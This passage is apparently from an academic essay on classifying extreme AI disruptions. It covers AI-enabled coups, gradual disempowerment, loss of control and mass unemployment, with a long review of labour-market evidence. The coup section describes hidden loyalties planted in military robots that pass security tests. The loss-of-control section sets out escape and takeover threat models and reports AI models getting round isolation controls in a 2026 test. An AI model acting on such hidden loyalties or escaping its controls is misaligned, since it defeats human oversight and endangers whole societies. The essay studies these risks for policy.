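Structured surveys of experts, called expert elicitation, can at least produce probabilities that someone can later check. They work best for questions that will have a clear answer in a few years, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test. But experts on AI capabilities have no special authority on whether a future society would be worth living in. Collingridge distrusted experts more generally, because large organisations and governments commission much of their work. Genus and Stirling mention his example of the leading authority on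 environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Agreement among experts can also be misleading. The scientists who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination, but many of those he consulted felt the discussion was a formality. Hansen and Tickner conclude from this that experts should report their disagreements openly. An elicitation about AI could do this by publishing the full spread of answers and asking economists, historians and political scientists as well as engineers.

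Citizen deliberation is better suited to evaluating outcomes than to forecasting them. A randomly chosen group might hear evidence for several weekends and then say which losses its members would never accept in return for cheaper public services. Their discussions could also expose assumptions that engineers share without noticing. But the group would judge by present values, and future people could not take part. Genus and Stirling add that public engagement often has little influence because the important commitments are made elsewhere, sometimes before the public is consulted. They also criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected.

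People need to predict less in a staged rollout because they can learn from each step. A government could let AI agents handle parking fines in one city, then in ten, and then move on to housing benefit, with staff ready to take over at each stage. This follows Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can take in small steps. A false alarm also does less harm, because a pause between stages sacrifices much less than a ban.

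Each stage of a rollout has to be large enough to reveal the harm and small enough to reverse. That may be impossible for effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. If one firm replaces its junior staff with AI, they can find work elsewhere and labour-market indicators may barely move, but if every firm does so, those workers have nowhere else to go. A staged rollout also depends on someone having the power to stop it, and a company whose rivals have already moved on to the next stage will be reluctant to wait.

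## Concentrated power and the loss of human influence as test cases

A staged rollout of AI works only if somebody has the power to stop it. Three outcomes that writers on AI often call unacceptable would take that power away from most people. A small group could use AI to seize a state, people could gradually lose their influence without anyone seizing power, or AI systems could escape human control. Under the working test, each outcome is extreme if the harm is grave, reaches many people, persists, and damages society's ability to correct its mistakes. The test does not measure how likely an outcome is, so the evidence for the steps leading to it must be assessed separately.

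### Seizing power with AI

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take over the government in Moscow. They formally commanded the army, the secret police and state television. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation. A very small group, or even one person, might then take over an established democracy. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

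1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.
2. AI systems could become able to do most of this work.
3. The people who control the AI systems could make them loyal to a single leader.
4. So a few people could seize power without winning over anybody else.

A head of government could seize power openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only her. Someone at an AI company could do it secretly by building a hidden loyalty into military robots. The robots would pass every security test and act on that loyalty only on the day of the coup. Or a small group of insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could resist the group.

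No government has yet replaced its army with machines, so the evidence is indirect, though it is fairly good for the first step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. A government cannot treat those people or the groups they come from too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does.

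The second step is a forecast. The third has some support, since developers can already build an owner's or a government's preferences into a model. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) mentions two examples, both far milder than a robot that would fire on a parliament: reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, and Elon Musk's description of the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

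The main doubt is whether a small group could get that far before anyone stopped it. For a long time, an automated army would need people to make its chips, run its power stations and repair its robots, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. Other centres of power would also have AI. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes rather than argues that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades. He does note that even after the Cold War, other nations and companies were strong enough to check the US government.

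These checks are weaker than they look. People can automate an army without knowing that they are helping with a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to automate their defence anyway, because those that rely on human soldiers could fall behind their rivals. Foreign powers might deter a new dictator from attacking them but fail to protect the dictator's own citizens, as they often have before.

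Checks that depend on human labour would also weaken as automation spreads, since a general strike puts little pressure on a government whose power stations run without workers. Checks that divide control over the machines could last longer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against misuse, shared access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If the army and the police used systems from different companies, and both systems refused orders that a court had declared unlawful, a plotter would have to corrupt both. Such safeguards have to exist before a coup, because nobody could impose them on a ruler who already controls the machines.

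Of the three outcomes, a successful coup of this kind fits the test most easily. It meets the first two conditions because it takes political liberty from a whole nation and probably the lives of some who object. It also meets the fourth, since citizens could no longer vote the rulers out, sue them or safely criticise them. Persistence is less certain. Many military regimes have fallen within a decade or two, often because the officers quarrelled or the soldiers changed sides. A ruler with obedient machines would be safer from both, so the coup would probably meet this condition too, unless the machines proved unreliable or the ruler died without an heir they would obey.

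### Gradual disempowerment

After a coup, somebody is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which nobody plans a takeover and each AI system does roughly what its users ask, but people still end up with almost no say in what happens. They call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because none of them could function without human work.
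2. AI could replace people in much of that work, and competition will push firms and governments to let it.
3. As economies, cultures and states come to need people less, people lose both kinds of influence over them.
4. These losses reinforce each other, because wealth can buy political influence and political power can shape culture.
5. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect important decisions, and eventually perhaps unable to survive.

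Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the first step with coffee. Shops stock it because customers have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that income would stop reaching workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose out to faster rivals. Students might also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which would hasten the change before AI could do those jobs.

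The argument about culture rests on an analogy with evolution. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to disappear, because communities that adopt them lose out to others. AI systems could remove this limit. If they wrote a destructive movement's songs, answered its critics and recruited its members, the movement could keep spreading even if its followers fared very badly.

For states, the closest historical evidence comes from countries that rely on oil revenue. Political scientists call them "rentier states", and have found that governments that need little tax from their citizens can become less dependent on their approval. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Norway gives some reason for doubt, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. However, Norwegians still do most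 of the work of governing and defending the country, and AI might take over that work.

One proposed remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. The state might keep paying generously, but if it stopped, people would have little to bargain with.

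People might delegate to AI willingly and be glad they did. A patient could prefer an AI doctor that never hurries, and voters could choose an AI tax office because it makes fewer mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. In what they call "relative disempowerment", people stay rich or become richer, crime falls and public services improve, but people's share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach larger audiences than before, yet have little influence over the states that surround them. About culture, they say such an outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

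They also call it an enormous loss of human potential if people can no longer direct resources to ends they choose. That may not persuade someone who is content with the ends the AI systems choose. A better reply is that people may change their minds and find they can't take back control. A woman who gives her son power of attorney over her money gives up little as long as she can revoke it. If no bank or court would recognise the revocation, she has given up a great deal, even if her son has managed the money well so far.

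The means of revoking a delegation to AI might disappear in the same way. People could still vote, but the ministers they elected might rely on AI systems to draft laws and to explain existing ones. An oversight board might need more AI to understand the decisions it was reviewing. Strikes would lose their force, and a state with very capable surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Even if a parliament ordered its automated civil service to hand the work back to people and the software complied, the country could then fall behind competitors that had kept their civil services automated.

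This reply is an objection only to delegation that people can no longer reverse, and it holds only if they would notice their loss of influence too late to use their remaining power.

Jedlička disputes that assumption. He argues that gradual scenarios portray the public as a passive audience, although large technological changes have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI use during its 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that many workers AI displaces are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union, for example, may cushion them with its stronger labour protections and social security, so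 he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

Jedlička's historical cases support both sides. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on how studios may use AI, and they had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. So resistance can work while employers need people, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will fade. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could stay cautious without becoming poorer or less secure.

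Even if Jedlička is right, the result might not be peaceful. He imagines two opposing blocs, one of people who depend on AI for their living and one of people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. He also suggests that the most consequential disruptions may come before advanced AI arrives, from the expectation of it. That would make permanent disempowerment less likely and violent conflict more likely.

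Because people's material position could vary so much, the test gives different results for the two versions that Kulveit and colleagues describe:

| Condition | Relative: people stay well off | Absolute: people struggle to meet basic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm | Disputed, but met if losing self-government counts as losing liberty | Met |
| Wide reach | Met | Met |
| Persistence | Met if any country that went back would fall behind the others | Met, for the same reason, and because poor people have even less leverage |
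| Damage to corrective capacity | Met once people cannot take the delegated powers back | Met |

The comfortable version of losing influence therefore becomes extreme only after a certain point, and people may be unable to tell when a country has passed it. Before that point, people have made many convenient arrangements that they could still cancel. The absolute version is much easier to classify, but more would have to go wrong for it to happen. Governments would have to let their citizens sink into poverty during an economic boom, and no democracy with an automated police force has yet faced that choice.

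### Losing control of AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold even for obedient AI. The more familiar fear is that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will be unable to stop them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts an example credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which engineers tell a very capable AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The system has no ill will towards people, but it takes over the Earth's resources, which they also need, to build more computers for the task.

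The example relies on two claims. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make it kinder. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that some intermediate aims help with nearly every goal. Extra computing power would help a system prove theorems or cure diseases, and it can do neither if somebody switches it off. Catastrophe also requires that the system is capable enough to get the resources it wants and that people fail to interrupt it in time.

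Stix and colleagues describe another route to loss of control. As firms and governments give AI systems access to power grids, weapons and laboratories, society may enter what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goal or even an ordinary malfunction. They think a society that stayed in this state would be highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. As with the argument from ruin, this conclusion is weaker if engineers keep reducing the danger.

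OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a security test in July 2026, AI models got around the controls isolating them and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that AI systems can escape particular restrictions while pursuing a task, but not that they want power for its own sake or that people could never regain control.

One reason for doubt is that AI agents may never become as single-minded as Minsky's. Bales, who assumes this for the sake of argument, mentions several possible explanations. Present training methods might produce agents with limited aims. Customers might avoid unpredictable agents or prefer tools that leave a person in charge, and regulators might restrict the more dangerous designs. These explanations are plausible, but most describe the typical product, and a single developer who built something more dangerous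 could be enough to cause the harm.

Whether loss of control is extreme depends on how it is defined, and Stix and colleagues found that official definitions differ. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only when people have no clear path to regaining control, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may include reversible losses. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader and includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Taken literally, that would cover minor failures, such as a shop's chatbot offering a customer an unauthorised discount.

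The chatbot meets none of the test's conditions. An AI system that shut down a country's hospitals for a week would cause grave and widespread harm, but the harm would not persist in the required sense if engineers could restore the hospitals. The government could also still hold an inquiry and change the rules. Extinction meets the first three conditions, which is enough for mass death. If AI systems left people alive but permanently controlled what they could do, all four conditions would hold. A policy that treats loss of control as extreme therefore needs something like the report's narrow definition, or it will forbid many ordinary software faults.

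### When the harms add up

Kasirzadeh classes the Minsky example as a "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt and very large event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and AI surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Her point is that no single AI application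 in the story poses an immediate existential threat.

Bales proposes a similar model based on the idea of a polycrisis, a set of crises that make each other worse. He divides it into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages.
2. Together, these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

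The second claim is the distinctive one. Suppose terrorists use AI to help make a virus, while other people use it to spread false stories about vaccines. The stories would do limited harm without an epidemic, and doctors could contain the virus more easily if people trusted them. When both happen at once, many more people die.

Neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh shows that such a catastrophe is likely. Bales compares his approach to NASA's planning for a space mission, where engineers look for failures plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside possible benefits, such as AI that defends computer networks better than it attacks them. That is reasonable when looking for dangers, but it means his model cannot show how often the benefits would prevent a catastrophe.

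One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, a local health crisis that soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most of these recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that harm spreads quickly than that it becomes permanent.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also have feedback that corrects problems, as when a scandal leads to a new law. The objection is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does allow for local recoveries along the way, but she does not explain why these would keep falling short.

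Harms that a society could cope with separately could overwhelm it together, as in this invented example. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage to its institutions each year, and three uses of AI, say fake news reports, mass surveillance and automated layoffs, each cause 4 units a year. The society can cope with any two of them, but all three cause 12 units, so 2 remain unrepaired after the first year. Suppose also that each unrepaired unit lowers the yearly capacity for repair by half a unit, because damaged courts, newspapers and ministries work less well. The backlog then grows to 5 units after two years, 9.5 after three and about 26 after five, which leaves no capacity for repair in the sixth year.

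The government could have prevented all of this by banning any one of the three uses at the start. After two years, banning one is no longer enough, because the other two cause 8 units of damage a year and the society can now repair only 7.5. Yet the backlog is then only 5 units, about half of what the society could once repair in a year, so few people would call the situation extreme.

This makes it hard to pick out a small, separate class of extreme disruptions and prevent them. The final collapse meets the test's conditions, so it belongs in that class. But preventing it means restricting something that leads to it, and none of the three uses in the example would meet those conditions if officials assessed it alone. There is also no obvious reason to ban one use rather than another. Gradual disempowerment raises the same difficulty, because it could come about through thousands of individually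 harmless decisions, such as letting an AI system set a bus timetable. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should stop treating the social harms of AI and existential risk as separate subjects.

The difficulty is smaller for a coup, because one group's plan connects the steps, and some steps, such as building a secret loyalty into a military robot, are alarming in themselves. It is also smaller for a decisive loss of control, if people can identify the system that would cause it. The idea of a separate class therefore works better for some of these outcomes than for others, and better for end states than for the choices that lead to them.

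The size of a harm also depends on how people divide it up. Bales notes that one could separate the harm from disinformation spread on Monday from the harm from disinformation spread on Tuesday, but he rejects this division as neither natural nor useful. Companies can divide up a harm in a similar way for ordinary reasons. If twenty firms each sell a chatbot that slightly weakens people's trust in the news, each can test its own product, honestly report a small effect and release it.

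## Lasting mass unemployment as a test case

Layoffs can add up, just as small losses of trust can, which makes unemployment a borderline case for prevention. Societies have long managed modest job losses but may be unable to manage much larger ones.

### Three stages of job loss

Suppose an insurance company automates its claims department and a 35-year-old clerk loses her job. She lives on savings and benefits for eight months, then finds slightly worse-paid work at a hospital. This is temporary displacement. It may hurt her badly, and in a bad year it may happen to millions of people, but it doesn't last. She can still vote, and she regains her bargaining power once an employer needs her. Under the working test, temporary displacement should be managed rather than prevented.

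Even if unemployment is temporary for the economy as a whole, some workers, such as a 59-year-old who loses a job, may never work again. Also, if AI made each new occupation obsolete within a few years, repeated short spells of unemployment could take up much of a working life.

Suppose that for a generation, a quarter of the people who want jobs can't find one, but the state pays them enough to live on. The disruption would be widespread and lasting. Whether the harm is grave depends on what a livelihood is. If it is only an income, these people still have one, but many people also get status, company and a reason to get up in the morning from their jobs. Pensioners often live well without work, which suggests that a decent life doesn't require it. However, most of them worked for decades first, and few people look down on them for stopping. A 25-year-old who has never been able to find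 a job has no such work history and may face stigma.

Lost bargaining power affects the test's fourth condition, corrective capacity. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei said that the balance of power in a democracy depends on the average person having leverage through creating economic value. People who live on state payments can vote but can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues raised the same worry about states funded by AI taxes. Shares that households own are harder to take away than a monthly payment, which a minister might cut in one budget. So this stage becomes extreme if the recipients could no longer defend their support, or if losing the status of work is a grave harm in itself.

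Lasting unemployment without income support clearly meets the first three conditions. The historical evidence on corrective capacity is mixed. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and voters backed a government that introduced unemployment insurance in 1935. In Germany, where around 30% of workers were unemployed in 1932, the crisis helped bring to power a party that ended free elections. Employers in both countries eventually needed workers again, which might not happen after AI had replaced them.

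The two lasting stages can involve the same AI systems and the same number of jobs, but they differ in who gets the money. A government could therefore prevent mass poverty without preventing automation, provided it can tax the new wealth and remains willing to share it.

### Anthropic's tiers

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Economic Policy Framework*, a set of proposals for the US government. It matches policies to three levels of unemployment:

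| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, simpler occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| 2. Recession-level | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or can't find a first job |
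| 3. Transformative | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support with a common minimum, new taxes, more public money for work such as care and teaching, possibly a basic income or a public fund that invests in AI |

Anthropic treats a temporary shock and a lasting fall in demand for labour as different problems, and warns that some remedies for a shock could be harmful if the change lasts. For instance, a tax credit for keeping staff might tie people's incomes more closely to disappearing jobs. The capital accounts take years to grow, so they have to start in Tier 1 and would do little for someone who loses her job soon.

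Under the framework, if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, at the levels described in Tier 2, Anthropic would also support government regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers. The company insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to those that don't. But the list of Tier 2 measures includes no such regulation, so it's unclear how strict the limits on pace would be.

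Anthropic would support pacing at 10% unemployment, well before the outcome became extreme, since nine in ten people in the labour force would still have jobs. That makes sense if unemployment is heading much higher, but less so in an ordinary recession. US unemployment also reached 10% in October 2009, long before AI agents existed. Anthropic recommends watching other signals too, including wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income.

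Anthropic sells the technology that would displace these workers, so it has a financial reason to prefer public spending to limits on sales. Public money would fund most of its proposals for the first two tiers. It includes levies on AI use only among the options for Tier 3, a scenario for which it says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies. But it also says it will pay its fair share, and it has committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme. The proposals also have to be judged on their evidence, which Anthropic reports fairly candidly. For wage insurance, it cites favourable results from the United States and less encouraging ones from Canada and Germany.

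Amodei's statements have changed in tone. In the May 2025 interview, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone used a model. A year later, he was citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something once it becomes cheaper, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's whole working day. But he immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause a big disruption.

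Lichtenberg offers two explanations: Amodei learned something new, or gloomy forecasts became politically awkward. Amodei's statements don't strictly contradict each other, since half the entry-level jobs could disappear before new work replaced them. The original forecast also runs until 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute it.

### The economics of slowing automation

People often assume that slowing automation would protect workers by making everyone else poorer. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that it can make the economy more efficient, even if the government has no wish to redistribute income. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

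1. Displaced workers take a long time to move into new work.
2. Their incomes fall most in the early years, when they can't borrow enough to cover the gap.
3. Firms ignore this early loss when they decide how much to automate.
4. So firms automate too much and too fast, and the government can improve matters by slowing them down.

Access to borrowing can determine whether a worker gains or loses from automation. Suppose automation costs a clerk $10,000 this year but raises her income by $12,000 in total once she has retrained. If she could borrow cheaply against her future wages, she would be better off. But no bank will lend to her, so she falls behind on the rent, and a dollar now is worth $1.50 of later income to her. Her $10,000 loss is then equivalent to losing $15,000 later, which is more than the $12,000 she gains. Her employer can borrow, so the same delay between costs and benefits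 is only a minor inconvenience for it.

Using a model with realistic numbers, Beraja and Zorzi find that firms automate considerably faster than is best, and that slowing down raises welfare by 4%. Much of the benefit remains even if the government provides generous social insurance. They published this in 2022, before ChatGPT, so the 4% is not an estimate for AI agents.

The result depends on Beraja and Zorzi's assumption that the government can tax automation but can't fully make up for workers' inability to borrow. If the clerk could retrain in a week, get a loan, or be compensated for her loss exactly when she needed the money, this reason for slowing automation would disappear. The argument is mainly about temporary displacement, since it concerns workers who move to new jobs slowly, and it supports giving the clerk time to retrain. If no new job will ever exist for her, a slower rollout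 only postpones the loss, though a government might use the extra years to set up income support.

Governments could also influence which technologies companies develop. Anthropic cites *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, to support the claim that governments should steer or sequence a very disruptive technology if their means of redistribution are imperfect.

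A hypothetical example of two AI products for hospitals shows why redistribution matters. A robot nurse would make its owners 130 richer and nurses 30 poorer, a total gain of 100. An assistant that helps nurses treat more patients would bring the owners 20 and the nurses 40, a total gain of 60. If the government can move money without loss, it should choose the robot and transfer 70 from the owners to the nurses. The nurses then gain 40, the same as with the assistant, and the owners gain 60 instead of 20.

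But suppose half of every transfer is lost to tax avoidance and administration. Giving the nurses 70 then means taking 140 from the owners, who end up 10 poorer than they were before the robot. Both groups would prefer the assistant. In this example, steering is better whenever less than about 64% of the money taken from the owners reaches the nurses. Steering also requires officials to know early which product will help workers, and companies selling robots will have a strong incentive to call them assistants.

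### What the labour market shows so far

The United States does not have mass unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. About 1.9 million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

The fall in unemployment is less reassuring than it looks, because it happened when the labour force shrank by about a million. The number of people with jobs also fell slightly, by about 120,000. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at 62.5% instead of falling to 61.8%, and none of the extra people had found work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1%. This is an upper limit, because some of the people who left will have retired or gone back to college. The figures give no evidence that AI caused them to leave.

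The evidence on young workers is more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. In the data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

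Some of the study's findings point towards AI as the cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, and departures from existing jobs did not increase. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports similar results from government records. It finds that employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of lower hiring.

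Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. Young workers' employment growth is about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to about 9 points once they account for how many people in each occupation have been to college. That could mean something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it does the kind of work they trained for. Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

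Remote work is the main rival explanation. Managers may find it harder to supervise beginners who work from home, and those beginners learn less from colleagues. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) note that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

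However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own analysis, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The teams' results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in jobs at US firms that use ADP, while Lambert and Schindler measured juniors' share of new hires in four countries. Lambert and Schindler also say that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. The dispute matters for policy because employers can respond to the problems of remote work with mentoring and more days in the office. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls remote work "a much more manageable problem" than widespread displacement by AI.

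Other studies find little or no harm to young people from AI. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, report that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is compatible with the ADP results, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a restaurant job is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses, so total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

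The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed occupations, so the institute doubts that AI is driving the rise. But a general slowdown and AI could both be hurting graduates.

In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 US firms. Entry-level employment at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. AI may not have caused this growth, because growing companies have more money for both software and staff. These firms could also be growing at the expense of competitors that then stop hiring.

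### Telling an early warning from noise

Monthly job figures are too noisy to show whether AI is causing lasting mass unemployment. The first estimate for September 2026 was a gain of 29,000 jobs. The government raised this to 60,000 in November, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut it to 3,000 in December. Anyone who blamed AI for a weak month, or dismissed the danger after a strong one, might have had to reconsider within weeks.

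National totals such as the unemployment rate could also barely change even if one generation of office workers were badly hurt. People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall in employment for that exposed group comes to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

A real warning sign should persist as other explanations fade, as the gap in the ADP data did when it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A real warning sign should also appear in independent data, and the Census Bureau results partly confirm the gap. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers could look at occupations that are highly exposed to AI but mostly done on site. If junior hiring falls there too, remote work is unlikely to be the main cause.

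The warning signs of lasting mass unemployment would be a decline in hiring that spreads from junior to experienced workers, firms dismissing staff as well as hiring fewer, and people staying unemployed for longer. A decline in junior hiring alone would not yet be such a warning, even if AI is causing it. The signs would be especially worrying if the economy were growing, because in an ordinary recession output falls along with employment. So far, the ADP data show no comparable decline among experienced workers and no rise in departures.

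Managers' plans give an earlier but less reliable signal. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners but also for experienced workers. If firms do hire fewer experienced workers because of AI, the effect will have spread beyond the young.

### Whether new work will appear

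The case against expecting lasting mass unemployment is that automation has repeatedly made societies richer without leaving most people out of work. When a machine makes a service cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the money they save on something else, and somebody has to do the new work. Lichtenberg reports that Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, cited agriculture, electricity and the internet as precedents when he appeared alongside Amodei in May 2026.

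New jobs may also be harder to see at first. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation because much of the new employment comes from firms that don't exist yet. In US Census data going back to 1978, successive groups of new firms built up employment, and each group kept about 80% of its initial jobs. Studies that follow a fixed set of existing firms can miss some of this employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for firms entering and leaving their sample, but concede that ADP's customers may not fully represent new businesses.

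The kind of work also affects managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring someone. Rost and Stephany asked half of the managers in their study to imagine needing extra capacity for standardised entry-level tasks, and the other half to imagine needing it for entry-level tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context. Willingness was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale for the complex tasks. Junior jobs could therefore survive by becoming more difficult, but this would help beginners only if they can learn to do complex work without first doing simple work.

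The reply is that earlier machines replaced people at some tasks, while AI might become a general substitute for labour. Suppose a law firm's lawyers spend 1,000 hours a year drafting 100 contracts, at ten hours each. If AI does 90% of the work, each contract takes a lawyer one hour, and the firm needs 1,000 contracts a year to keep its lawyers equally busy. Much lower prices might raise demand that far, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If AI does 99%, the firm needs 10,000 contracts. If AI does all the work, no number of contracts will keep a lawyer busy.

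The lawyers could move to other occupations, as displaced workers usually have, but a general substitute could do most of that work too. Some jobs would probably remain because customers want a person, as many parents do for childcare, but there might not be enough of these jobs for everyone. Anthropic accepts that if AI becomes a general substitute across most of the economy, realistic retraining and job-matching policies may fail to restore full employment.

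Nobody has shown that AI will become so general, and even then employment might not disappear. A company short of computing power could still pay people to do some tasks, but would have little reason to pay them more than the AI would cost. Anthropic mentions economic models in which output doubles while wages collapse. Most people in such an economy might have jobs that didn't pay enough to live on, and the official unemployment rate could still be 5%.

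## Turning criteria into thresholds and warning signs

Officials who decide that lasting mass unemployment is intolerable still need to settle which figure to watch, how bad it has to get, and what they must do then. They can settle these questions in advance by setting a threshold, which is a level of capability, risk or observed harm at which a stated action must follow. The choice of figure matters because a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss a collapse in wages if unemployment stayed at 5%.

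Fixing the level in advance matters because people easily find excuses for a risk they have already taken. Companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

### What a threshold can measure

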